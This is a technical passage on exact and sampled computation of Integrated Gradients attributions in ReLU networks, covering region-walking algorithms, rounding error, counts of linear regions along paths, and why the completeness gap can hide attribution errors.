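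Each step of the walk passes two vectors forward through the network, the current point and the direction of travel. The direction goes through the same weights as the point but without the biases, and inactive units set their entries of it to zero. This gives each unit a pre-activation z and a rate of change v. If the activation pattern stayed the same, z would reach zero after a step of −z/v. The smallest positive step over all units in all layers leads to the next boundary. The longer steps may be wrong, because a unit that switches earlier can change the rates of units in later layers, but this does no harm because they are recomputed in the next region.

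At the baseline of the worked network, the pre-activations of h₁, h₂ and the top unit are −1, 1 and 1, and their rates are 3, −2 and −4. The candidate steps are therefore 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. The walk takes the smallest and reaches α = 1/4, where the top unit turns off. ExactLine finds this crossing only when it processes the second layer. The next step, of 1/12, leads to 1/3, where h₁ turns on and the top unit's rate changes from −4 to −1. The top unit is already negative, so it cannot reach zero while its rate stays negative. At 1/2, h₂ turns off and the top unit's rate becomes 3. One more step, of 1/6, reaches 2/3, where the top unit turns back on and the final region begins.

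ExactLine stops after processing the last layer. The walk stops when it reaches a point with the same activation pattern as the end of the path, which is a sound test because a straight path never re-enters a region. Gamba and colleagues also stop if no unit gives a finite step or if a step overshoots the end, though they never saw either happen.

Rounding can leave a point just short of a boundary, where it still has the old activation pattern, so the walk could stall there. To prevent this, Gamba and colleagues set a minimum step τ, so the method can miss regions shorter than τ. This may be why the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) classes the method as approximate, while they describe it as exact. With τ = 10⁻⁶ and double-precision numbers, 2% of the regions they found were no longer than τ.

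The two methods differ most in memory. For every endpoint, ExactLine stores its position α, the layer that introduced it, and the full vector of values at the current layer. On ImageNet networks this often took hundreds of gigabytes, so the software splits the path and processes the parts one at a time. The walk stores only its current point and direction, plus the list of crossings. For IG it would not need the list, because it could add each region's gradient to a running total as it goes.

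The walk takes one forward pass per region, and the passes must run one after another. To compensate, Gamba and colleagues walk along 1,024 lines at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Even so, for an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they estimate roughly 78,000 forward passes, about as many as in 200 epochs of training. ExactLine must run the layers in order, but it can process all the endpoints within a layer together. It therefore suits a single explanation with thousands of crossings, while the walk suits large batches of inputs on a machine with limited memory.

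Gamba and colleagues argue that exact analytical methods cannot scale to realistic networks because they go neuron by neuron and unfold convolutions into large sparse matrices. ExactLine does neither, since it evaluates each convolution at the endpoints in the ordinary way. Gamba and colleagues also replace max-pooling with average pooling to keep their networks piecewise linear. This wasn't necessary, because max-pooling is already piecewise linear and the walk could treat a change of maximum as another kind of boundary.

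Statisticians use similar procedures in selective inference, which corrects p-values when a hypothesis is tested on the same data that suggested it. For instance, a network might pick out a region of a scan, and someone then tests whether that region is abnormal. The correction requires knowing where along a line of possible data the network would have produced the same selection. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Neural Network-based Image Segmentation by Selective Inference* (2020) covers the line in finitely many steps by combining results for different settings of the activations' linear pieces. The software package *si4onnx* (2025) automates the search for any piecewise-linear network saved in ONNX, a standard file format. It finds each interval by narrowing it after every ReLU or max-pooling layer.

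### Running times

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *SyReNN*, present a tool of that name that runs ExactLine in parallel on an ordinary processor and extends it from lines to flat two-dimensional regions. They timed it on 100 lines in each of three convolutional networks:

| Network | 100 lines | Average per line |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20.8 s | 0.2 s |
| Medium | 183.3 s | 1.8 s |
| Large | 615.5 s | 6.2 s |

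The machine was a desktop with an Intel Core i7 and 32 GB of memory. The times cover the search for segments but not the gradient computations, and exact IG can need thousands of gradients per image. In 2019 Sotoudeh and Thakur reported that ExactLine was much slower on ImageNet networks, taking over an hour, and they attributed this to very large max-pooling layers. None of the networks in their experiments had max-pooling.

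These figures are dated and reflect the software and hardware of the time more than the method. Sotoudeh and Thakur named GPUs as the next step, and Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) wrote a GPU version in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*. They tested it on an image generator followed by a facial-attribute classifier, with nearly 100,000 units in total. The exact computation often ran out of memory on a 12 GB card, which is small by today's standards.

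Their own method, ApproxLine, saves memory by replacing runs of short neighbouring segments with a box that is sure to contain them. It bounded, to within 0.002, how often an attribute stayed the same along a line, in under 30 seconds on average. ApproxLine cannot replace exact IG, because a box gives only a range for each unit's value. If the range includes zero, the unit may be on or off, so that part of the path has no single gradient to use.

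Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, maps all the regions in a bounded part of the input space, not just those along a line. As in ExactLine, the basic step is to compare a unit's sign at the two ends of an edge and, if the signs differ, place a new point by linear interpolation. The program handles millions of cells in seconds on a consumer GPU. In two dimensions it was on average 20 times faster than SplineCam, an earlier tool that kept its data structures on the CPU.

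The number of cells grows so quickly with the number of inputs that Berzins calls the method impractical beyond eight inputs. IG can avoid this problem because its path is an affine function of α. Absorbing the path into the first layer gives a network whose only input is α, so finding the crossings is a one-dimensional problem however many pixels the image has.

### Rounding error

Computers store numbers to limited precision. Two of the crossings in the worked network, 1/3 and 2/3, have no exact binary form, so even there the computed positions are slightly off. The jump formula from the previous section gives the effect on the attributions. If the computed position of crossing k is αₖ + ε instead of αₖ, the attribution to feature i changes by

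−(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ε Δgᵢᵏ

At α = 1/4 the gradient jumps by (2, 0), and the first feature changes by 2 along the path, so an error of 10⁻⁶ in that crossing's position would change IG₁ by 4 × 10⁻⁶ and would not affect IG₂.

A segment's contribution is proportional to its length, so missing a segment of length 10⁻⁶, or giving it a neighbour's gradient, changes IG by at most 10⁻⁶ times the difference between the two gradients, times the change in the feature. If a line crosses 10,000 regions and 2% of them are no longer than 10⁻⁶, those 200 take up at most 0.0002 of the path. Rounding can also put two close crossings in the wrong order, but this affects only the short stretch between them. A long segment still gets the right gradient, because its midpoint is far from either end.

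Sotoudeh and Thakur store segments and polygons by their corner points, partly because an error then puts a corner slightly out of place, which is easy to interpret. If the boundaries were stored as equations, the effect of a small error in a coefficient would grow with distance along the boundary, and the errors would compound from layer to layer.

A small error in a unit's value can cause a large error in the position of its crossing. Berzins checked that the units that should be zero at each computed corner were close to zero. On a network with four layers of ten units, the largest discrepancy was about seven orders of magnitude smaller than the width of the input domain. Berzins points out that this is not the error in the corner's position. If a pre-activation has an error of δ and changes at a rate v along the path, its crossing moves by δ/v, so the crossing is poorly determined when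 v is small.

For f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.00005), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.9999), the pre-activation rises by only 0.0001 over the whole path and crosses zero halfway along. An error of 10⁻⁷ in the pre-activation, typical of single-precision arithmetic, can move the crossing from 0.5 to 0.501. This changes the attributions from about (0.5, −0.5) to about (0.499, −0.499). Their sum is off by only 10⁻⁷, so checking completeness would not reveal the error. The problem gets worse as the path becomes more nearly parallel to the boundary, and in the limit the path runs along the boundary, where IG is undefined.

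Higher precision removes the problem when the crossing exists but is hard to locate. A network's stored weights are all rational numbers, and ExactLine only adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and compares, so every crossing on a path between rational points is rational too. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running SyReNN on exact fractions, or running it normally and then confirming the result at higher precision. Comparing the activation patterns just inside the two ends of each segment is a way to check for missed crossings with less computation. If the patterns match, both points lie in the same activation region, and so does everything between them, because the region is convex.

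## How many regions a path crosses

The exact sum needs one gradient per segment, so the amount of computation depends on the number of crossings. The architecture alone does not determine that number, even roughly. If every weight and bias is zero, the whole input space is a single region. At the other extreme, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a construction by Telgarsky in which 3n + 4 units produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, so 64 units are enough for a million teeth. But the sawtooth needs very precise weights. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases, most of the structure disappeared.

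### Networks with random weights

Hanin and Rolnick proved that when the weights and biases are random, as they are before training, the average number of regions a line crosses grows in proportion to the line's length times the number of units, not exponentially with depth.

The argument takes one unit at a time. Suppose the network has a single input x, and let z(x) be a unit's pre-activation before adding its bias b. The unit switches where z(x) = −b. Over a short stretch dx, z changes by |z′(x)| dx, and the unit switches there if −b falls in the range that z has just covered. The chance of this is |z′(x)| dx times the probability density of −b at z(x). To switch many times, a unit would need a z that swings back and forth across the same level, and a bias that happens to match that level. Adding up the chances over the line and over all units leads to the bound

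expected crossings ≤ 2 · C_grad · C_bias · length · number of units

Here C_grad is an upper bound on the average size of any unit's gradient, and C_bias is the highest value of any bias's density. A similar result holds for a fixed line through an input space with many dimensions.

Depth affects the count only through C_grad. With the usual scaling of random weights, the upper bound on C_grad grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. For a network with 1,000 hidden units, this sum is 0.1 if they are arranged in ten layers of 100 and 10 if they are arranged in a hundred layers of ten. So the count is independent of depth only if the layers are wide enough.

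The theorem behind the bound assumes that the weights have a joint probability density, and that the biases still have one when all the other parameters are known. This rules out exact coincidences, such as two biases that are always equal. The bound also requires the weights and biases to be independent.

Hanin and Rolnick expect the density conditions to also hold during training, but independence is harder to defend because training adjusts all the parameters together. In their companion paper on activation patterns, they do not assume independence, but they point out that nothing guarantees the two constants stay bounded during training. A trained network with steep gradients or tightly clustered biases could have many more crossings. The companion theorem also excludes shared weights, and therefore convolutional networks. Both theorems average over networks, so they do not cover a line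 that someone picks after looking at the weights.

### A formula that levels off

The bound grows without limit as the path gets longer, even though a first-layer unit can switch only once. Özkan and Hirsch derive a formula that levels off, for fully connected networks with normally distributed weights and biases, a fixed number of layers, and widths that grow in proportion to one another.

Özkan and Hirsch use the Kac–Rice formula, a standard way to count the zeros of a random function. At each point of the line, the formula multiplies the probability density of the function being zero by the function's average steepness when it is zero, and it integrates this product along the line. In a deep network the pre-activations have kinks, but once the earlier layers are fixed, a pre-activation is affine with Gaussian coefficients on each segment between kinks. They therefore apply the formula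 segment by segment.

In a wide network, a pre-activation at input x has variance close to A + B‖x‖², where A comes from the biases and B from the weights. Both depend on the layer. For a path from an all-zero baseline to x, Özkan and Hirsch's result reduces to

expected switches in a layer of n units ≈ (n/π) arctan(‖x‖ √(B/A))

This is exact for the first layer and a good approximation for later layers if they are wide. An arctangent never exceeds π/2, so each layer contributes at most about n/2 switches on average. A random network with 10,000 units would therefore have at most about 5,000 crossings on average on such a path, however bright the image.

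The crossings are unevenly spread. A layer can contribute n/2 crossings, and half of these lie within a distance √(A/B) of the baseline, so they move closer to it as the biases shrink. If the biases are zero, scaling the input scales every pre-activation by the same factor, so no unit switches between the baseline and the input, and IG equals gradient × input.

*Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* derives the same arctangent differently, for networks with one input and infinitely wide layers. Over the entire line, it gives the average mentioned earlier, one switch per unit.

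Özkan and Hirsch checked their formula on random networks with one input. With three layers of 64 units, the interval from −1 to 1 contained 68.7 affine pieces on average, compared with a predicted 69.1. The worst-case bound for this architecture is 65³ = 274,625. In their setup, a layer of 128 units followed by one of 64 should give about 86 pieces, but the reverse order should give about 76, because units in later layers switch less often within that interval.

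These formulas count switches that leave the output's slope unchanged, but such switches are extremely rare in wide random networks. Özkan and Hirsch also counted switches and kinks in the output along lines between real data points, before and after training. The two counts agreed in 159,094 of 159,100 measurements. The six exceptions all came from one trained network, where the slope changed too little for the test to detect. Merging segments with equal gradients would therefore save almost no work in networks like these.

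### Counts in trained networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur counted segments on the paths that IG uses. For three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the paths from a black image to the test images had on average about 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 segments. They also mention running ExactLine on networks with over 60,000 units. If the largest of the three is one of these, its paths average fewer than one segment for every four units. These counts are far below any worst case, but 14,065 gradients is still a lot for one explanation, and sampled sums usually need far fewer.

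How training changes the count depends on where the line runs. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and counted regions along infinite lines through the origin and a training image. The count began at about one region per unit, fell slightly early in training and then recovered. If the pixel values are not re-centred, the origin is the black image, so the path from a black baseline to a training image is part of such a line and crosses at most as many regions as the whole line.

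Özkan and Hirsch found larger changes with a data set of 569 breast tumours, each described by 30 features. They trained networks to tell malignant tumours from benign ones, and counted switches on the same lines before and after training. Before training, the formula predicted 47.1 switches on lines between two malignant tumours in a network with two layers of 64 units, and the measured average was 46.5. After training, the counts had changed as follows:

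| Ends of the line | Two layers of 64 | Three layers of 64 | Third layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two malignant tumours | −24.1% | −27.3% | −48.5% |
| Two benign tumours | −22.5% | −25.9% | −45.1% |
| One of each | +18.6% | +15.5% | +30.5% |
| Two random points | −4.3% | −9.2% | −17.7% |

For IG, this suggests that the exact sum takes less computation when the baseline is a real example from the input's own class than when it is one from the other class. In the two-layer network after training, the path would average roughly 35 switches with a same-class baseline and 84 with a baseline from the other class.

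Gamba and colleagues obtained a different result for image classifiers. They joined slightly shifted copies of a CIFAR-10 training image into a closed loop and counted the regions along it before and after training. Without data augmentation, training increased the count on every loop for VGG8, an eight-layer convolutional network, and on 79% of loops for the deeper ResNet18. These loops stay close to a single image, so they would cross fewer regions after training if they followed the tumour pattern. The two studies used different networks, data and line lengths, and it is not clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

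Training does not seem to bring networks close to the worst case. Qi and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 160 to 384 units and counted affine pieces along 200 random lines per run. Every count was far below the architecture's bound, which is about 39 million for five layers of 32 units. They also trained three-layer networks on one-input functions with a known number of affine pieces. By the bound, a function with 16 pieces needs at least 5 units, but the smallest network that learned it in most runs had 144. No network of up to 192 units learned a function with 24 pieces.

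The number of regions also depends on the difficulty of the task. Qi and colleagues trained networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 units on randomly labelled points, and counted all the regions in a square of the input space. There were about 1,152 before training. After 10,000 passes through the data, networks trained on 500 points had about 3,929 regions. Networks trained on 10,000 points failed to form a useful decision boundary and had only 68.

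A path can cross more regions without the function curving more along it, because neighbouring regions can have nearly equal gradients. Gamba and colleagues measured the area between the network's output along a line and the straight line joining the output's two end values. As they widened a ResNet18 trained with 20% wrong labels, the number of regions kept rising, but the area peaked at the width where the network could first fit all its training data, and then fell. Widening a network can therefore make exact IG require more computation even as the output along the path becomes closer to a straight line.

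### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. The fast gradient sign method produces one by changing every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. One explanation of why this works assumes that the image and its altered copy lie in the same linear region, so the gradient at the image remains valid along the whole path between them.

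Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this assumption by dividing the number of segments on a line by its length. Lines towards adversarial examples crossed many regions, and more than lines of the same length in random directions. On one of their image data sets, the median ratio between the two counts was 1.36 for normally trained networks, with the middle half of the ratios between 0.99 and 1.76. The gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average. Hanin and Rolnick's average over random networks does not apply to lines towards adversarial examples, because the attack uses the network's gradient to choose their direction.

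Networks trained to resist such attacks had up to five times fewer segments for the same change in input. The effect was strongest with DiffAI, which trains on guaranteed bounds on the network's output over a neighbourhood of each image. Exact IG may therefore need much less computation for these networks, though the measurements come from short lines around test images rather than paths to a baseline.

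### A lower bound from the two ends

One can quickly estimate the number of crossings on a particular path by running the network once on the baseline and once on the input, then counting the units whose state differs. Each of these units must switch at least once along the path, so the path has at least that many crossings if no two units switch at the same point. Units that switch together, as they can in convolutional networks, share a crossing, and the count is then a lower bound only on the number of switches.

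This count is exact for first-layer units, but it misses a deeper unit that switches twice. In the worked network, the top unit switches twice, so only h₁ and h₂ are in different states at the two ends. The count therefore gives a lower bound of 2, although the path has four crossings. The two missed crossings, at α = 1/4 and 2/3, are the only ones that affect IG.

The formulas in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* can be used to estimate how many crossings the bound misses in random networks. A unit's pre-activations at the two ends of the path are jointly Gaussian, and they have opposite signs with probability θ/π, where cos θ is their correlation. For a path from an all-zero baseline to an input that is large compared with the biases, this probability is 0.50 in the first layer, 0.43 in the second and 0.38 in the third. The average number of switches per unit is 0.5 in all three.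 With three equally wide layers, the bound would count about 87% of the crossings. The bound misses each unit's switches only in pairs, so without ties the true number of crossings exceeds the bound by an even number.

Checking more points along the path tightens the bound. In the worked network, one extra point at α = 0.4 is enough to count all four switches. The top unit and h₁ change state between the baseline and that point, and the top unit and h₂ change state between that point and the input. But as Gamba and colleagues point out, evenly spaced points can miss small regions, so even a fine grid gives only a lower bound.

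## The error of sampled sums

Most software computes the gradient at a set number of points along the path and averages the results, without locating the crossings. In a ReLU network each partial derivative is a step function of α, so the error of this average has an exact formula.

### Only cells with a crossing add error

A sampled sum divides the path into m equal cells. A left sum uses the gradient at the start of each cell, a right sum the gradient at the end, and a midpoint sum the gradient in the middle. A trapezoidal sum averages the gradients at the two ends, so it equals the average of the left and right sums. If no unit switches inside a cell, the gradient is constant and all four rules are exact there.

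Now suppose that one crossing falls inside a cell, a fraction t of the way along, and that a partial derivative is g before it and g + Δ after it. The true average over the cell is g + (1 − t)Δ. The left sum uses g, the right sum g + Δ and the trapezoidal sum g + Δ/2. The midpoint sum uses g + Δ if the crossing comes before the middle and g if it comes after. Subtracting the true average gives the errors:

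| Sum | Error in the cell's average | Largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −(1 − t)Δ | 1 × the jump |
| Right | tΔ | 1 × the jump |
| Trapezoidal | (t − 1/2)Δ | 1/2 × the jump |
| Midpoint | tΔ if t < 1/2, −(1 − t)Δ if t > 1/2 | 1/2 × the jump |

Each cell covers 1/m of the path, so these errors enter the attribution multiplied by (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)/m. Errors from different crossings add, even within one cell, because a step function is a constant plus one single-step function per jump, and both the integral and the sampled sum are linear. Hence

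|error in IGᵢ| ≤ c · |xᵢ − x'ᵢ| · (1/m) · Σₖ |Δgᵢᵏ|

with c = 1 for left and right sums and c = 1/2 for midpoint and trapezoidal sums. Crossings that leave the gradient unchanged drop out of the bound.

In the worked network the gradient jumps by (2, 0) at α = 1/4 and by (1, 1) at α = 2/3. With m = 5 these crossings fall in the second and fourth cells, at t = 1/4 and t = 1/3:

| Sum | IG₁ | IG₂ | Total |
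|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Left | −1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Right | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Midpoint | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Trapezoidal | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The right and midpoint sums give the first feature no attribution. Its jump sizes add up to 3 and its change from the baseline is 2, so the bound is 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 for the left sum and 0.6 for the trapezoidal sum. The actual errors are 0.87 and 0.27. Guaranteeing IG₁ to within 0.01 would take 300 trapezoidal cells, while the exact sum takes five gradients.

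More samples do not always give a more accurate result, because changing m changes where each crossing falls within its cell. Twelve midpoints give exactly (−1/3, 1/3) in this network, since both crossings then lie on cell boundaries. Seventeen midpoints give (−0.235, 0.353).

The bound assumes that every crossing falls in the worst place and that all the errors have the same sign. If crossings fall at random places within their cells, t averages 1/2 and the left sum is off by −Δ/2 per crossing on average. Over the whole path the jumps add up to the last gradient minus the first, so the average error of the left sum is

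−(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) [gᵢ(1) − gᵢ(0)] / (2m)

The trapezoidal sum differs from the left sum by exactly this amount, so it removes the bias but needs one more gradient. The remaining errors are positive for some crossings and negative for others, so they partly cancel. For 10,000 independent crossings with jumps of equal size δ, the trapezoidal bound is 5,000 δ/m (before multiplying by the change in the feature), but the typical error is only about 29 δ/m. This is probably part of why a path with thousands of segments can need only a few hundred samples.

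### Why the rates for smooth functions fail

Numerical analysis textbooks give better rates for the midpoint and trapezoidal rules. If M is the largest absolute value of the integrand's second derivative, their errors with m cells are at most M/(24m²) and M/(12m²), so doubling the number of cells should cut the error to a quarter. These bounds don't apply to a step function, because it has no second derivative at its jumps. Its second derivative is zero everywhere else, but setting M to zero would wrongly imply that a single cell always gives the exact integral.

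A single crossing at α = 1/3 is enough to show the true rate of convergence. Whenever the number of cells m is not a multiple of 3, the crossing lies one third or two thirds of the way along its cell, and the trapezoidal error in the average gradient has size exactly Δ/(6m), where Δ is the size of the gradient's jump at the crossing. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/m for these values of m, so going from 10 cells to 20 halves it.

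Recent papers on IG give first-order bounds, which also assume smoothness. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, bound the error of a right sum along a straight piece of path by L‖d‖²/(2m), where d is the vector from one end of the piece to the other and L limits how fast the gradient can change with distance. No finite L exists at a ReLU crossing, because the gradient changes there by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance. A bound for a ReLU network still shrinks as 1/m, but it depends on the sizes of the gradient jumps instead of L. Their bound also covers only the integral of the slope, which is the total of the attributions, so it does not limit the error for any single feature.

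The bound of Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, does apply feature by feature. They expand the integrand g(α) in a Taylor series around each sample of a left sum and keep the first derivative:

error ≲ ½ Σⱼ |g′(αⱼ)| (αⱼ₊₁ − αⱼ)²

In a ReLU network g′ is zero at almost every sample, so the formula as written gives an error of zero. However, their software estimates g′ from the differences between neighbouring gradients, which include the jumps. For equally spaced samples, the estimate is then half the sum of the observed changes in gradient, divided by m. This is half the worst case for a left sum, and what one would expect if each jump fell in the middle of its cell.

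Higher-order rules also lose their advantage in ReLU networks. Gauss–Legendre quadrature chooses its points and weights so that m points integrate every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built entirely from polynomials, and eight such points reduce its completeness gap to rounding error. In the worked ReLU network, five Gauss–Legendre points give (−0.716, 0.358). The error in IG₁ is 0.38, which is larger than the error of any five-cell sum except the left one.

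Gauss–Legendre points are closer together near the two ends of the path, and in the middle they are about π/2 times as far apart as equally spaced points. With m gradients, a jump of Δ near the middle can therefore cause an error of about 0.79 Δ/m, compared with 0.5 Δ/m for a midpoint sum. Simpson's rule, which is also popular for smooth functions, has a worst case of about 0.67 Δ/m.

When each cell contains many crossings with small jumps, the gradient can look smooth at the scale of a cell, so the error of a trapezoidal sum may at first shrink faster than 1/m. Once the cells are about as short as the segments, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

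### What the completeness gap misses

Someone who has only the sampled sum does not know its error. The usual substitute is the completeness gap, the difference between the total of the sampled attributions and f(x) − f(x'). The true attributions must add up to f(x) − f(x'), which takes two forward passes to compute. Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding samples until the total is within 5% of f(x) − f(x').

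The gap is the absolute value of the sum of all the features' errors, so errors of opposite sign cancel in it. Take a variant of the earlier example in which two units cancel along the whole path:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.3)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On the path the gradient is (0, 0) up to α = 0.3 and (1, −1) afterwards, so IG is (0.7, −0.7). A two-point left sum takes one gradient from each side and gives (0.5, −0.5). A one-point left sum gives (0, 0). Whatever the number of samples and wherever they lie, the two attributions are equal and opposite, and the gap is 0.

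A theorem by Feng and colleagues seems to rule this out, but it covers only the total error, not how that error is divided among the features. For a continuously differentiable function, they show that the completeness gap of a sampled sum equals the absolute quadrature error of "the corresponding path integral", and they use this to justify the gap as a measure of numerical error. Their proof adds up the features first, so the integral is that of the slope of f along the path.

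In the example, the slope is zero everywhere, so every sum gives the correct total of zero. This function has kinks and so doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, but the same problem occurs with smooth functions. The polynomial x₁² − x₂² meets every assumption, yet on the same path a two-point right sum gives (1.5, −1.5) instead of (1, −1), and the gap is again 0. The theorem is correct, but a zero gap proves only that the attributions add up to the right total.

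Nor does the failure depend on two units switching at the same moment. Add a third feature to the first example,

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.3) + x₃

and move the input to (1, 1.01, 1), with the baseline still at zero. The two units now switch at slightly different points, and the exact attributions are (0.7, −0.71, 1). The two-point left sum gives (0.5, −0.505, 1). Its total is 0.995, while the output changes by 0.99. The gap is about 0.5%, comfortably inside the recommended 5%, with errors of nearly 30% in two of the three attributions.

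The errors for an image's thousands of features can cancel. If the errors for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image had random signs and similar sizes, the gap would typically be more than 50 times smaller than the sum of the errors' absolute values. Swain and Singhi acknowledge that the gap is only a lower bound on the true error, but use it as their main numerical measure because they have no exact values to compare with.

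A small completeness gap can hide errors in individual contributions. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) divide IG further, among the chains of units that connect an input to the output. In a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, they examined the 16,384 chains from one first-layer unit to the logit for the digit 3, using images of that digit. With 8 samples, the overall completeness gap was below 1% of the change in output. Yet on 179 images, every chain received a contribution of exactly zero because the unit was off at all 8 samples. With 16 samples, this happened on 38 images.

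A stable ranking of features does not prove that the attributions are accurate either. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) attributed a language model's uncertainty about an answer to the words of the question. They used Expected Gradients, which averages over randomly chosen baselines and random points on the paths. On four test questions, with ordinary prompts as baselines, taking more samples hardly changed the ranking of the words (median rank correlation 0.995), but the attributions themselves differed by a median of 16%. With an all-zero baseline, the rank correlation was still 0.984, but the median gap was 0.64 on an uncertainty score that ranges from 0 to 1.

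Achara and colleagues conclude that a small gap can hide errors that cancel, and they add a second test that compares the full list of signed attributions at different sample counts. This is better than checking the total, but it can also fail. In the two-feature example, left sums with two and with four points both give (0.5, −0.5), so doubling the number of samples doesn't reveal that the answer is wrong by 0.2. Comparing several neighbouring counts would reveal the error, because five points give 0.6 for the first feature and six give 0.67.

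### Exact and sampled attributions on CIFAR-10

Sotoudeh and Thakur were able to measure the error directly, because ExactLine gave them the true attributions. They computed exact IG for every test image on the three CIFAR-10 networks whose segments they had counted, with a black baseline. For each image they also computed the usual left sum, with enough samples for the attributions to add up approximately to the change in output. They then averaged the relative error of the sampled attributions:

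| Network | Error of left sums that passed the completeness test |
|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% |
| Medium | 24.05% |
| Large | 45.34% |

So the standard procedure, followed as recommended, was off by a quarter or more on average. The test did not detect this error because it checks the totals, which were about right.

A second experiment asked how many samples would bring the attributions themselves within 5% of the exact values. Sotoudeh and Thakur increased the number one at a time. They soon met lucky guesses, where 5 samples, say, gave a very accurate answer and 4 or 6 a very poor one, much as 12 and 17 midpoints do in the worked network. To screen these out they required the error to stay below 5% for up to five further samples. The average numbers needed were:

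| Network | Left | Right | Trapezoidal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples, so they are somewhat too low. Sampling still takes much less computation than the exact sum if an error of 5% is acceptable. For the large network, the trapezoidal sum takes 223 gradients, while the exact sum takes one for each of about 14,000 segments.

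The trapezoidal rule needed 33%, 39% and 17% fewer samples than the left sum on the three networks, a useful but modest saving. For a smooth integrand, the error would fall as 1/m² for the trapezoidal rule and 1/m for the left sum, and the saving would usually be far larger at this level of accuracy. The results look more like those of two first-order methods with different constants.

For each network there were also images on which the trapezoidal sum had a larger error than both the left and right sums. This could not happen if all three sums used the same cells, because the trapezoidal sum would then be the average of the other two. But with the same number of gradients, the trapezoidal sum has one cell fewer, so it samples at different points and its error can be larger.

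Sotoudeh and Thakur still recommended the trapezoidal rule, and the official IG code later switched to it, with a comment referring to their comparison. They also recommended running ExactLine on a set of test images before deployment to find how many samples the network needs for a given accuracy, then using that many. This uses exact attributions where there is time to compute them and avoids relying on the completeness gap. But it assumes that later images resemble the test images, and an average over the test images is a poor guide to how many samples the hardest images need.

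### Placing samples unevenly

If the jumps cluster in one part of the path, spacing the samples equally wastes computation on the rest. Moving the samples does not change the quantity being estimated, because the integral along a fixed path does not depend on the speed of travel along it. A new sampling schedule can therefore affect only the numerical approximation, as Niwarthana and colleagues observe.

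The error bound shows how to distribute samples along the path. If the path is divided into equal intervals and interval j gets nⱼ evenly spaced midpoint samples, the bound for that interval is proportional to Vⱼ/nⱼ, where Vⱼ is the sum of the jump sizes in the interval. For a fixed total number of samples, the sum of these bounds is smallest when nⱼ is proportional to √Vⱼ. An interval with four times the total jump size of another should therefore get twice as many samples, and an interval with no jumps needs only one.

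Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) already use a square-root rule of this kind, which they found by experiment, in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*. They first evaluate the classifier's probability at the ends of a few equal intervals, then give each interval samples in proportion to the square root of the change in probability across it. Allocating samples in proportion to the change itself had left the flat intervals with almost none. In one of their examples, the probability had reached 0.83 a quarter of the way along the path and ended at 0.89, so most of the samples belonged near the start.

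On ImageNet photographs with the InceptionV3 classifier, their method reached the same completeness gap as even spacing with 2.7 to 3.6 times fewer samples, and ran 2.6 to 3.6 times faster. The extra forward passes took 0.2% to 3.2% of the running time. Using more than eight intervals worsened the results, because some intervals again received too few samples.

These results concern only the gap. The method puts its samples where the output changes, which is the quantity the gap measures, but individual attributions depend on where the gradient changes, and that can be somewhere else. If the worked network's path is split into four intervals, the output changes by −1, 0, 1/4 and 3/4 across them. With ten samples, the square-root rule would put about four in the first interval, none in the second, two in the third and four in the last. The gradient jumps inside only the third interval (the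 jump at 1/4 falls on a boundary), so eight of the ten samples go to intervals where one each would be enough. In the example with a zero gap, f never changes along the path, so the rule has no basis for placing samples.

Swain and Singhi look at the gradient instead. Their program, RiemannOpt, takes 200 images, computes gradients at 128 points on each path, and averages the size of the changes over all pixels and images. An optimiser then picks the sample positions that minimise the bound given above. The program does this once per model and uses the same positions for every later image. For IG with InceptionV3 the gradients changed fastest at about α = 0.1, where the picture becomes bright enough for the model to recognise. On about 40,000 ImageNet images the completeness gap, relative to the change in output, was:

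| Samples | Equal spacing | RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

RiemannOpt helps most when there are few samples, and by 128 samples it no longer helps. Because it chooses positions from the gradients of individual pixels, the gap is a fairer test here than it was for the previous method, though it is still a lower bound on the error. The sampled gradients can also miss a unit that turns on and off again between two neighbouring points, because the difference between the gradients at those points doesn't show it.

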